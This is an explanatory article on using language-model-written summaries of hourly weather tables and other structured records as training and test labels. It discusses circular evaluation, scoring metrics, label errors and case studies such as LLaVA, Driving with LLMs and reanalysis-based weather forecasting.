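# Labels written by a language model from structured data: their use as training and test targets, and the risk of circular evaluation

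## How a language model turns hourly records into labels

Supervised machine learning needs examples paired with correct answers, called labels. People used to write most labels, but researchers now often use a large language model instead. In one version of this practice, the model reads structured data, such as a table of one day's weather readings, and writes a short description. Researchers then use that description as the correct answer when they train or test a second model, which usually receives different data about the same day, such as camera images or raw sensor signals.

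This example uses an invented day in an invented harbour town. The full record has 24 rows, each covering the hour that starts at the time shown. Here are eight of them.

| Hour | Temperature (°C) | Wind (m/s) | Rain (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 9.1 | 3 | 0.0 |
| 06:00 | 7.4 | 2 | 0.0 |
| 09:00 | 10.6 | 4 | 0.0 |
| 13:00 | 14.8 | 8 | 0.0 |
| 14:00 | 13.9 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 15:00 | 11.7 | 13 | 4.2 |
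| 18:00 | 9.3 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 23:00 | 7.8 | 5 | 0.0 |

The hours from 16:00 and 17:00 brought another 3.1 and 1.5 mm, which takes the day's rain to 9.8 mm. All the other missing rows are dry, and none of them is colder than 7.4 °C or warmer than 14.8 °C. A language model with all 24 rows in front of it might write:

> The morning was dry with light winds, and the afternoon was wet and windy, with nearly 10 mm of rain between 14:00 and 19:00. The temperature reached 14.8 °C at 13:00, then dropped about three degrees in two hours as the wind rose to 13 m/s.

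That summary is decent, but it omits the low at dawn, and the word "blustery" appears nowhere in the table. Any two-sentence summary of 24 rows involves content selection, the choice of which facts to include.

The table is the source record, and the model that writes from it is the labeller. The student is the model that is trained on the labels, tested against them, or both. In this example, the student receives only hourly photographs from a camera on the harbour wall. Researchers score the student by comparing its text with a reference text, here the labeller's two sentences. An evaluation's ground truth is whatever it treats as the correct answer, even if that answer is wrong.

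| Role | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | The 24 rows, with units and place | The two-sentence summary |
| Student | The photographs | Its own summary |
| Judge (a language model that grades) | The student's summary, plus the reference text, the source record or both | A grade |
| Human checker | The label and, in a good set-up, the source record | A verdict or a corrected label |

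*Optimizing Multi-Agent Weather Captioning via Text Gradient Descent* (Liu, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade weather captions and gave it the hourly table for each one, so it had the data needed to detect a wrong maximum. A judge that gets only the reference text cannot detect when the reference is wrong.

### Why researchers do this

Researchers use language models to write labels mostly because human-written descriptions are scarce. Weather stations and wristbands produce billions of records, and people describe very few of them in writing. *SensorLM* (2025), which generates its own descriptions, reports that wearable-sensor data generally come without them. The largest open collection that *TimeCap* (2026) cites has only 5,648 question-and-answer pairs from 60 people, so *TimeCap* uses fixed rules to write captions. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang,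 Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for using model-generated data in general, since real data cost too much to acquire.

Expert time limits how many captions people can write. Liu's reference captions, for a dataset of 500 weather series, came from professional meteorologists with at least ten years of forecasting experience. Zhang (2026), in *Spectral-Aware Text-to-Time Series Generation with Billion-Scale Multimodal Meteorological Data*, used language models to produce about 105 million captions. At one minute per caption, a person would need about 875 years of full-time work to write that many.

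Weather is a partial exception to this scarcity because forecasters regularly write about it. *SynopticBench* (2026) contains more than a million samples that pair images of weather forecasts with discussions by the US National Weather Service. *WeatherSyn* (2026) uses a language model to split existing forecast reports into single days. *The promising potential of vision language models* (Steele, Monti and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the text of the Shipping Forecast, the British bulletin for sailors, from gridded weather data encoded as video. But these texts mostly describe the expected weather of a whole region, and one station's record of one past day rarely has accompanying text.

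### From record to label, step by step

The first step is to clean the records, which means dealing with gaps, duplicates and clock errors. In *EarthAlign*, Maani, Saeed and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that pairs captions of weather events with atmospheric data. They found the times 08:08:08 AM and 12:01:00 AM suspiciously often in an Indonesian disaster register, so they removed them and converted the remaining local times to UTC. A classic mistake at this stage is to store a missing rain reading as zero, which makes an unknown hour look dry.

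The record also needs units and a location. A wind of 13 is a strong breeze in metres per second but a gentle one in kilometres per hour. A temperature of 14.8 °C may be warm or cool depending on the town and the month, so pipelines often attach long-term monthly averages. With the wrong unit or the wrong month's average, the language model writes a fluent but inaccurate description of the weather.

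Code can compute the totals and extremes so that the labeller does not have to, and it can also look for events. Zhang's pipeline marks abrupt changes as the set of hours t where |∇x_t| > δ, meaning that a reading changes from one step to the next by more than a chosen threshold δ. With δ at 2 °C per hour, the harbour day has exactly one such hour, 15:00. Wind directions cannot be averaged like other readings, since the plain average of 350° and 10° is 180°, due south, when both winds blew from almost due north. Averaging the sines and cosines separately and taking the angle they define, atan2(mean of sin θ, mean of cos θ), gives 0°. When a computed summary fails, it is usually because an average hides the event. For example, the mean wind over the harbour day is about 5.8 m/s, which does not show what happened in the afternoon.

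Most of the choices are made in the prompt. Maani and colleagues instruct Gemini 3.1 Pro to add no fact that the input does not directly support, and they rule out unsupported modifiers such as "intense" or "rapidly". Those rules would probably exclude "blustery". The danger is that a labeller adds a plausible cause that the record does not support. On the harbour day, the temperature fell as wind and rain picked up, and a labeller could easily write that a cold front passed, although the record has neither pressure nor wind direction. A sample prompt in Zhang's paper makes this mistake. Its rule ties a cold front to a sharp temperature drop plus a pressure rise, but the sample answer tags a cold front even though the sample input has no pressure reading.

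In Zhang's pipeline, another model, DeepSeek-V3, next compares each caption with the computed features and sends back any that contradict them, for instance by mentioning rain when precipitation is zero. This filter treats the computed features as ground truth, so it can't catch errors in them. A panel of eight meteorologists with doctorates then checks quality, with a reported pass rate of 94.2%. Zhang at one point calls the finished captions "expert-written", though language models drafted them.

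Finally, researchers split the pairs into training and test sets; Zhang uses a 7:2:1 split for training, validation and test. If neighbouring days from one station fall in both the training and test sets, the model is tested on data similar to what it saw in training. The training and test labels also come from the same labeller, because the split divides a single pool.

### Two systems that write reports from hourly tables

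*A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) already describes a product idea that covers the labelling step. The system, AI-Meteorologist, gives GPT-4o an hourly forecast table up to five days long, along with geographic details and 20-year monthly averages of temperature and rain. GPT-4o returns a summary, a causal explanation, its own confidence level and any warnings. A second agent turns these into a bulletin, and a third writes the code for the plots.

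In their sample prompt, Sukhorukov and colleagues ask for four to six sentences with "interpretive insights" and no plain listing of values. Maani and colleagues ask for nearly the opposite, so the two prompts would produce quite different labels from the same harbour day. Sukhorukov and colleagues also tell the model that it is summarising past or present weather, not forecasting, which is odd because the table is a forecast. They leave quantitative evaluation of the explanations to future work.

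*Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which adds six-hour and daily statistics computed in code and, to save space, drops the hourly rows for forecasts of five to ten days. The model must also give three to five keywords and a "proof" that points to the numbers behind them. In four trial reports from October 2025, this worked well for Da Nang in Vietnam, where the system picked out a day with 130.8 mm of rain and warned of flooding.

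The Manila report is less successful. It describes the daily maxima as slightly below the long-term average and, in the same sentence, as a "mild warm anomaly". Sukhorukov and colleagues attribute the keyword to thresholds and reference values that may need refining for the tropics. That seems generous, because the sentence contradicts itself wherever the threshold is set. A reader of the bulletin can ignore the mistake, but if the keyword were used as a training label, it would count as the correct answer.

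### The closest published matches

*MotionTeller* (Zhang, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full arrangement, using data on human movement. It took wristband recordings from a US health survey, with one activity value per minute, and averaged each day into 24 hourly values on a scale from 0 to 1,000. GPT-4o described each day from these 24 values, with five worked examples that included human-written summaries. The student model was trained to produce GPT-4o's text from the 1,440 minute-level values, without the hourly table, and was tested against other descriptions by GPT-4o. The experiments used 7,769 such pairs, one day per person, so no person appeared in both the training and test data. Two raters, the first author and a research mentor, scored 30 of GPT-4o's summaries of data from an earlier survey round, giving average scores of 28.3 and 28.6 out of 30.

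This is very close in structure, because the labeller turns an hourly table into a summary of the day, and that summary is both the training target and the test reference. But it has one variable where weather has several, and the student's input is a finer-grained copy of the data given to the labeller. A student given harbour photographs has a harder task, because photographs are a different kind of evidence and may not contain the facts in the label at all.

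EarthAlign is the closest match in weather research. Each of its 553,738 records has four captions, which Gemini wrote from event metadata such as type, place, date and any reported measurements. The student model receives 63 atmospheric variables on a grid. An annotator approved 421 of 440 sampled captions. EarthAlign differs from the hourly case in that its captions come from an event register, and its student learns to match captions to weather data rather than write them. Where a record gives only a date, Maani and colleagues pick one of that day's 24 hours at random for the atmospheric snapshot. On the harbour day, that method would pair "a wet, blustery afternoon" with a dry hour about four times in five.

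Zhang's weather captions describe up to a week of hourly station readings, but they are the input to a model that generates weather series, not its target. In *OpenTSLM* (2025), the labeller writes from a plot of the series. In one worked example in *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a captioning benchmark, a model without the numbers invented values. If this example is typical, a plot is a riskier source than the numbers. None of these studies combines an hourly weather table with a student that sees only images.

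### How scores compare two texts

In their evaluation of MotionTeller, Zhang and colleagues report scores that compare the student model's text with GPT's labels. They nevertheless write that the evaluation concerns agreement with the activity data, not with a possibly imperfect GPT label.

Overlap scores such as ROUGE-1 count the words two texts share. The common F1 form of ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the reference reads "rain fell from 14:00 and the wind peaked at 13 m/s", which is eleven words when split at spaces. A student that writes the same sentence with 3 in place of 13 gets the wind speed wrong by 10 m/s, but it shares ten words with the reference and scores 20/22, or 0.91. A student that writes "an afternoon of showers with strong winds reaching 13 m/s" gets the wind speed right but shares only two words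 and scores 4/21, or 0.19.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, compares runs of one to four words. If p_n is the share of the student's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, BLEU is (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4), with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. The sentence with the wrong wind scores 0.81, and the paraphrase scores zero because it shares no three-word run with the reference.

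Embedding scores are meant to give credit for similar meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word or a text, so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Some scores use one embedding per text, while BERTScore compares individual words. It finds the closest match in the student's text for every word of the reference and averages the similarities, then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. This gives "showers" credit for matching "rain", but it may also give 3 a good deal of credit for matching 13.

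In *Comparative Evaluation of Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Applying Large Language Models*, Dhruv, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how far embedding similarity can mislead. They asked a small model about climate projections for single map squares and compared its answers with template answers, many of them reworded by GPT-4. The embedding similarity was 0.83, but a script that checked the values, units and scenarios gave an accuracy of 0.29. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, similarity rose only to 0.90, while accuracy rose to 1.0. The test set had only about a dozen questions, so the scores are imprecise, but the gap between 0.83 and 0.29 is too large for the small sample to explain.

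Embedding scores also bunch together near the top of their range, so a score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what a poor answer gets on the same test. MotionTeller's student reached a BERTScore of 0.924, and GPT-4o with the raw minute values in its prompt got 0.906. In Liu's study, human experts gave plain one-step captions 5.40 out of 10 and the best system's captions 8.34, but the BERTScores were closer, at 0.751 and 0.845.

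## When a model-written summary can count as ground truth

All of these scores measure how close a student's text is to a reference text, so they mean little if the reference is wrong. The case for using a language model's summary as the reference rests on five premises:

1. The source record is accurate.
2. The labeller reports the record faithfully.
3. The student receives different or poorer input, so the label contains information that the student cannot simply copy.
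4. The summary contains the facts that its users need.
5. The scoring method accepts other correct wordings.

If all five premises hold, a student model that scores well has probably inferred the day's weather from its own input. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some of the replies are better than others.

### The record and the labeller

Weather stations sometimes record faulty readings, and the filters meant to remove them can also be wrong. *WIND-Bench* (Bazlen, Buster and colleagues, 2026) compiles hourly readings from US stations and compares its own filter with the strictest one in MADIS, the government archive that supplied the data. During the windstorm that led to the Marshall Fire in Boulder County, Colorado, on 30 December 2021, the MADIS filter rejected 33 of the 66 wind readings for 14:00, including those from all four airport stations. Most of the rejected readings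 were high. The filter compares each station with its neighbours, and in the mountains a real gale at one station can look like an error. A label written from any of the four filtered airport records would have had a gap in the middle of the storm.

Nobody can measure exactly how often a filter goes wrong in this way. Dunn, Willett and colleagues noted in *HadISD* (2012), a database of readings from more than 6,000 stations, that nobody can know for certain whether a given value is valid.

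A reference can be useful even if it is imperfect. An anemometer is much better evidence of wind speed than a photograph, and its errors are unrelated to the student's, so they should lower every student's score by a similar amount and mostly preserve the ranking. This argument works for ordinary days but is weaker for storms, where filters make many of their mistakes. In Colorado in 2021, the MADIS filter kept 52.0% of all readings above 10 m/s, while the filter designed by Bazlen and colleagues kept 96.7%.

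The labeller can misreport even a correct record. *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025), a survey of models for satellite and aerial images, concludes that model-written captions "inevitably contain errors", whereas captions written by people or by fixed rules are usually accurate. But researchers still have the record, so they can check the label against it. A program can compare every number in the harbour summary with the table, and researchers can use another language model to check looser claims. For example, *Beyond Seeing* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to compare an image description with separate notes on the regions of the image, mark unsupported claims, rate their severity and rewrite the text. In such a check, however, a true detail missing from the notes looks the same as an invented one.

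### Why the student's input matters

Suppose two student models train on the same labels for the harbour town, but one receives hourly satellite images and the other receives the 24 rows that the labeller used.

| Feature of the label | Student with satellite images | Student with the 24 rows |
|---|---|---|
| A dry morning and a wet afternoon | Infers it from the clouds, with some errors | Finds it in the rain column |
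| Nearly 10 mm of rain | Makes a rough estimate | Adds up the column |
| 14.8 °C at 13:00 | Guesses from cloud and season | Copies the value |
| No mention of the low at dawn | Learns the labeller's habit | Learns the labeller's habit |

A little probability makes the difference precise. Training usually pushes a student to give high probability to the labels in its training set. With enough data, its probabilities approach p(y|x), which is how often label y occurs with input x. If the labeller worked only from the record r, then

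p(y|x) = Σ_r p(y|r) · p(r|x),

where the sum runs over all possible records. The term p(r|x) is how likely each record is, given the student's input, and p(y|r) is how likely the labeller is to write y for that record.

For example, suppose a certain cloud pattern comes with a wet afternoon on 70% of days, and the labeller calls half of all wet afternoons "blustery" and never uses the word for dry ones. A well-trained satellite student will write "blustery" for this pattern with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The 0.7 describes the weather, and the 0.5 describes the labeller's word choice. The student with the table has only the word choice to learn, because the table shows whether the afternoon was wet. For a wet afternoon, its probability of writing "blustery" is 0.5.

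Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. It can be useful, for instance to get a small model that writes like a large one and costs less to run. But testing the model against more labels from the same labeller measures how closely it resembles the labeller. The satellite student's test also measures something about weather, though the formula shows that the labeller's tendencies still affect the score.

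Giving a model the same data that the labeller used is not circular when each question has one correct answer, as in an arithmetic exam where pupils get the numbers the teacher used to prepare the answers. *ZEPHYRUS* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) let language models write code to query a weather dataset and tested them on questions about the same dataset. For most tasks, code that people had written or checked computed the correct answers, so identical input did no harm. An open-ended summary is different because many summaries of the same day are correct, and the labeller's choices decide which one becomes the standard. The wristband system MotionTeller is closer to the case of a student that sees the labeller's table, because its student model received a finer-grained version of the labeller's data.

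The opposite problem occurs when the student's input lacks facts that the labels contain. A photograph does not show whether the temperature was 14.8 °C or 13.5 °C. A student trained on labels that include the temperature learns to state a typical value with false precision, and a student that leaves it out scores lower. Researchers can remove unrecoverable facts from the labels or give the student better input. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Sensor2Text*, used a model that processes video to train one that receives only data from wearable sensors. They noted that body movements alone may not distinguish cutting a cucumber from cutting a potato, and they added other signals, such as muscle activity, to help tell such actions apart.

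Images also contain facts that the record lacks. *Enhancing Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier set of satellite-image captions because ChatGPT wrote them from only land-cover types and their proportions, which left the captions without accurate information about the images. In the harbour example, the camera might show fog, but the table has no column for visibility, so a student model that correctly mentions the fog would get no credit for it.

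### What users need, and how they would put it

A sailor wants the peak wind, while a gardener may care more about the low temperature at dawn, which the example label omits. A prompt that just asks for a summary lets the labeller decide which facts to include, and a student that makes a different but equally reasonable choice gets a lower score. Researchers can reduce the problem by naming the intended user and listing the required facts before they generate labels. Varambally and colleagues developed their human-written tasks with a domain expert and took some reference reports from forecasting agencies. Several references per item also help, since they can include different facts, but a list of required facts seems better because several summaries from one labeller may all omit the same thing.

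The premise about wording fails badly for overlap scores, which rate the harbour sentence with the wrong wind speed far above the correct paraphrase. A judge that receives the source record can accept a paraphrase, although judges have biases of their own. Researchers can also evaluate summaries without a reference text. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) has people look at an image and highlight the smallest parts of a model's answer that the image does not support. This method accepts any correct wording, but it finds only false statements. A student could write only vague, true statements without being penalized, so the method needs a separate check for missing facts.

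### LLaVA: labels for images that the labeller never received

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), by Liu, Li and colleagues, introduced LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The team needed many example answers, but few existed. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains that no strong model that could process images was publicly available to write them. The team therefore used a text-only version of GPT-4 and described each image to it in words and numbers.

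The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. GPT-4 received the captions and a list of objects, with the coordinates of a box around each one. For one photograph, the captions described people packing luggage into a car, and the boxes gave the positions of a person, a backpack and a suitcase. GPT-4 used this kind of input to write 158,000 samples on about 80,000 images: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required reasoning. People wrote only a few examples for the prompts.

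The student received the photograph without the captions or boxes, so it had to find in the pixels what GPT-4 had read as text. That part of the design is sound, but the source record is weak because a few captions and boxes leave out most of what is in a photograph. *To See is to Believe* (2023), which introduced a replacement dataset, gives examples of GPT-4 questions and answers that were wrong.

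The evaluation was more circular than the training. For the first test, the same GPT-4 pipeline wrote 90 questions about 30 COCO images, and GPT-4 wrote the reference answers from the captions and boxes. GPT-4 then graded both the references and LLaVA's answers from 1 to 10, again without the images. LLaVA's score was 85.1% of GPT-4's, while a version not trained on GPT-4's samples scored 21.5%. Much of that gain must come from learning to follow instructions at all, but some may come from learning to write like the judge, and the score does not separate the two.

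A second test used 60 questions about a more varied set of 24 images. People prepared detailed descriptions of the images, which improved the source record, but GPT-4 still wrote the reference answers and did the grading. LLaVA scored 67.3%, and BLIP-2, an earlier model, scored 38.1%. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade one set of LLaVA's answers three times and got almost the same results each time. This shows that GPT-4's grading was consistent, but it could still be wrong.

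Another of their experiments shows that a student given different input may not use it. On a science exam with multiple-choice questions, they let text-only GPT-4 settle cases where its answer differed from LLaVA's. Accuracy on questions with an image rose from 88.0% to 89.0%, even though GPT-4 could not process the image. They say this is because some of these questions do not need the image. A harbour test should therefore include a run with photographs from the wrong day. If the score hardly drops, the student has mostly learned the town's usual weather.

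### Driving with LLMs: labels from a simulator

Six months after LLaVA, *Driving with LLMs* (Chen, Sinavski and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar method to simulated road scenes. The source record was the simulator's own state: the positions and speeds of cars and pedestrians, the traffic lights and the planned route. This record is accurate by construction because it doesn't depend on sensors. Code turned it into short lines of text, such as a pedestrian's distance of 11.94 m, and added the actions of a driving program that the team had trained by trial and error. GPT-3.5, in the role of a driving instructor, then wrote 160,000 question-and-answer pairs, 16 for each of 10,000 scenes. The team kept a separate 1,000 scenes for evaluation.

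The student received the same scenes in a new format, as lists of numbers. The only information it lacked was the driving program's actions and a measure of the program's attention. This is very close to the case of the student with the weather table, so most of the training was distillation.

GPT-3.5 also graded the answers from 0 to 10, using the text description of each scene. Chen and colleagues scored 230 randomly chosen pairs by hand as a check.

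| Answers | Grade from GPT-3.5 | Grade from people |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" every time | 2.92 | 0.0 |
| Answers shuffled at random | 3.88 | 0.26 |
| Student without the first training stage | 7.48 | 6.63 |
| Student with both training stages | 8.39 | 7.71 |
| GPT-3.5's own answers | 9.47 | 9.24 |

Chen and colleagues call the two sets of grades comparable, and both give the same ranking. People gave GPT-3.5's own answers a grade of 9.24, which also suggests that the labels were mostly right. But GPT-3.5 gave almost four points to answers that people graded close to zero.

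The simulator also allowed direct measurement of errors. The best student misjudged the distance to a traffic light by 6.6 m on average, compared with 0.4 m for a model without a pretrained language model. This difference is not apparent from the student's grade of 8.39 alone.

For this dataset, GPT-3.5 had to include a driving question that the scene data could not answer, and to reply that the data was insufficient. This is worth copying because such labels teach a student model to decline when its input lacks the information needed, which would help with the temperature in the harbour photographs.

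### What came next

Labellers that can process images soon replaced the text-only method. By November 2023, *To See is to Believe* had used GPT-4V, which accepts images, to write new training data for LLaVA's successor. In work by He and colleagues, such models described about 210,000 satellite and aerial images from several perspectives, and language models merged the descriptions into 1.3 million captions. A model trained on part of this data beat the previous best on several tasks with 4.2% as many training pairs, although the researchers say some invented details remain.

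A labeller that receives the image can describe much more of it, and its labels become more accurate. But the student now has the same input as the labeller, so the training becomes distillation again.

Some newer tests avoid the problem by giving people a larger role. For *ViCrit* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model corrected existing captions. Annotators then planted one error in each by changing a noun phrase, and two other annotators checked the result. The student must find the error, so its score does not depend on whether it writes like o3. For driving, Chen and colleagues named closed-loop testing as their next step. In such a test, the model's commands move the simulated car, and researchers can measure how well it drives without any reference text.

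### The same problem in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has a version of this problem without language models. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather on a global grid by combining a physics-based model's short forecasts with observations. The best known is ERA5, from the European forecasting centre ECMWF. An analysis is a similar estimate made in near real time to start a forecast. Both are partly model output, yet most AI weather models learn from them, and researchers commonly treat them as the truth to score forecasts. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a project that compares AI weather and climate models, requires training on ERA5 and also scores the results against it, while acknowledging that observations only weakly constrain some ERA5 variables, such as rainfall.

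Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, call this a "circular paradigm". They scored seven AI models over India against ERA5 and against 458 weather stations, and the errors were 15–45% larger against the stations. That gap probably overstates the effect of circularity, because a station measures one point and a grid cell covers many square kilometres, so even a perfect gridded forecast would differ from the station.

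Rankings are better evidence, because the mismatch between points and grid cells affects every model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The ranking of AI and physics-based forecasts depended on whether the AI model had learned from the reference used as truth. AI models tuned on the operational analysis clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts when that analysis was the truth, but the physics-based forecasts gave better probabilities for records at some lead times when ERA5 was. An AI model trained only on ERA5, and tested on 2020 data, came last against the operational analysis but beat the physics-based forecasts against ERA5.

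The AI models tuned on the operational analysis again did best when forecasts were scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations. For record heat three days ahead, the better of the two improved on the physics-based forecasts by 10%. The station readings are not fully independent, since both ERA5 and the operational analysis incorporate them, but neither AI model was trained on them directly. Quality control can also make station data depend on reanalysis. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes its station scores as independent of reanalysis, yet it identifies outliers by comparing station readings with ERA5.

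A team that tests a model against a reference it made itself can also miss the model's weaknesses. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, trained one model to turn observations into a grid and another to forecast that grid. The forecasts beat three physics-based systems for every near-surface variable and lead time when scored against the team's own grid, but they were slightly less accurate than one of those systems on temperature after 14 hours when scored against station measurements.

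Model output can still be useful for training. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained a forecasting model partly on station readings and found strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Himalayas. They added 2,000 artificial stations per hour, with values taken from reanalysis and ECMWF forecasts, which greatly reduced the biases. They tested the model against real stations, including a random 5% kept out of training. The same division would suit weather summaries, with model-written labels for most of the training and independently checked labels for the test.

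### Three hard cases

**A faulty sensor.** Suppose the harbour anemometer jams at 13:00 and reports 8 m/s for the rest of the day. The labeller faithfully describes a moderate wind all afternoon. The photographs show rough water, so the student writes that the wind was strong, and it loses marks for being right. Bazlen and colleagues flag any run of four or more hourly readings that stay constant or change in a straight line, which would catch this fault. (The same rule would be useless for rain, because it would flag every dry spell.)

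Brief spikes can be harder to catch. One Florida station reported a wind of 108.7 m/s on an otherwise quiet day in March 2021, and the reading passed the strictest MADIS filter. The top hurricane category starts at about 70 m/s, so a summary faithful to the data would have described an impossible storm. When a sensor is in doubt, it is sensible to drop its readings from the reference and keep the rest of the label.

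If the 15:00 row is missing, the harbour day loses its wettest hour, and the recorded rain falls from 9.8 mm to 5.6 mm. Filling the gap with the average of the hours on either side raises the total to only about 7.5 mm. Counting valid hours does not catch the error. *Probabilistic Transformers* requires at least 20 valid hours before it computes daily statistics, and this day has 23.

The gap may not be random either, since a storm can disable a sensor. Bazlen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own rule on incomplete days, although in the records they inspected, frequent gaps usually seemed to accompany other sensor faults. An accurate label would give "at least 5.6 mm, with one hour missing". The scoring then has to treat 5.6 mm as a minimum, so that a student model is not penalized for estimating 10 mm from the photographs.

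**A summary can state a cause that the record does not contain.** For example, a labeller might add the cold front to the harbour summary. The driving labels have a similar weakness. GPT-3.5 had to infer the reasons it gave for the driving program's actions, because its input described the scene, the actions and how the program's attention was divided, but not why the program acted as it did.

An unsupported cause may still be true. A front may well have crossed the harbour that afternoon, and a student with satellite images might have better evidence of it than the labeller did. But a checker with only the table can't confirm or reject the claim, so it is hard to score. If a weather chart for the day shows a front, the claim can stay in the reference, with the chart added to the source record. Otherwise the claim should be removed, and mentioning a front should not affect a student's score.

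## The errors and habits that model-written labels carry

Labels can have faults other than an unsupported cause. Each sentence below is plausible in a label for the harbour day but has a different fault.

| Fault | Example | What the 24 rows contain |
|---|---|---|
| Misread value, unit or time | "The wind peaked at 13 km/h" | 13 m/s, which is 47 km/h |
| Wrong total or extreme | "The day brought 8.8 mm of rain" | 9.8 mm, counting the first and last wet hours |
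| Omitted fact | "Temperatures reached 14.8 °C" | Also a low of 7.4 °C at dawn |
| Vague word with a private threshold | "The rain had stopped by evening" | 0.4 mm in the hour from 18:00, then none |
| Claim beyond the record | "A cold front passed" | No pressure and no wind direction |
| Uniform style | "The morning was dry, and the afternoon was wet", in the same pattern every day | Nothing that calls for this pattern |

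A program can catch the wrong unit and the wrong total. The sentence about the evening is harder to check, because it is true if "evening" means midnight and false if it means 18:00. Uniform style is not an error in any single label, and people notice it only when they read many labels together.

### Misread values and invented weather

In *Prompting AI to write short weather reports*, Waite (2023) gave several chatbots the coded report from the airport in Lincoln, Nebraska, where the temperature was 22 °C (72 °F). Waite told them in the prompt that the readings were in Celsius and asked for Fahrenheit. ChatGPT 3.5 still reported 22 °F, which is well below freezing, and predicted "a slight warming trend" to 80 °F, although the forecast it received contained no temperatures. In another attempt, it mistook the temperature and dew point, coded as 22/11, for the day's high and low. With a revised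 prompt, it correctly reported 72 °F but added possible showers that were not in the forecast.

GPT-4 handled Lincoln correctly, and Waite called its report for Boston "spot on". But that report gave 72 °F, while the recorded 22.8 °C converts to 73 °F. The one-degree error hardly matters to a reader, but Waite missed it while looking for errors. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chasing Shadows* that model-written labels can look correct and still have subtle flaws. They list such labels among nine common pitfalls in security research on language models. They reviewed 72 papers, which openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

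Times and units cause similar trouble. Kasner's *Assignment* collects results from a university course in which participants had small open models write weather reports. One record gave the sunrise as 1711601215, which is 04:46 UTC in seconds since 1970. A model put the sunrise at 17:11, apparently by reading the first four digits as a clock time. In a Czech report for Amsterdam, another model changed a wind of 10.28 m/s to 10.28 km/h. The digits match the record, so a check that ignored units would miss the error. A third report described a wind of more than 10 m/s as gentle, and a participant objected that this was about twice the speed of a gentle breeze on the Beaufort scale.

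### How often models get the data wrong

These examples don't show how often such errors occur. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, made an early attempt to measure this on fresh data. They had three open models with 7 billion parameters each, and GPT-3.5 for comparison, write texts from 500 records, including five-day forecasts for 100 towns and cities. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 then separately marked every wrong or unsupported word in the texts.

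The crowdworkers found at least one error in 76–86% of the open models' texts, and GPT-4 found at least one in 89–94%. For GPT-3.5's texts, the figures were 61% and 76%. The abstract's figure of "more than 80%" is right for the three open models together, but the crowdworkers found errors in 75.6% of Zephyr's texts. Weather was the worst of the five subjects, with an average of more than eight errors per forecast and at least one error in over 90% of them. One model turned a field for the rain in a three-hour period into "The rain will last for 3 hours".

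Those models are now long out of date. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, repeated the test on the same records with newer models. Their main judge was GPT-5.1, which compared each text with the data. These are its average counts per weather forecast, for models that had no special training for the task:

| Model | Wrong facts | Claims the data cannot confirm | Misleading statements | Forecasts with any error |
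|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.06 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.70 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 49% |

From the smallest model to GPT-4.1, wrong facts fell by a factor of 15, but claims that the data could not confirm fell by only about a third. A current model would probably misread the harbour table less often than these figures suggest, because GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026 and a five-day forecast leaves more room for error than two sentences about one day. It is less clear whether a current model would also avoid adding the cold front, since unsupported claims seem to decline much less as models improve.

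Part of the pattern in the table may reflect how GPT-5.1 sorts errors into categories. Song and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the Qwen models. It was stricter overall, finding an error in 97% of Qwen3-32B's forecasts, but it counted only 0.07 unconfirmable claims per forecast and more than twice as many misleading statements as GPT-5.1 did. People also have difficulty classifying errors consistently. When three researchers marked errors in a sample of the texts, their average counts for each system agreed well on wrong facts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but no better than chance on misleading statements (−0.07).

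Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested claims that require counting, with words such as "all", "most" and "no". Four open models each wrote 20 claims about each of 100 invented tables with 15 rows. If R is the set of rows that a claim concerns, and S is the set of rows with the stated property, then

most(R, S) is true when |R ∩ S| > ½|R|.

On the harbour day, only two of the six afternoon hours (12:00 to 18:00) were dry. The claim "most of the afternoon was dry" is therefore false, even though it refers only to things in the table.

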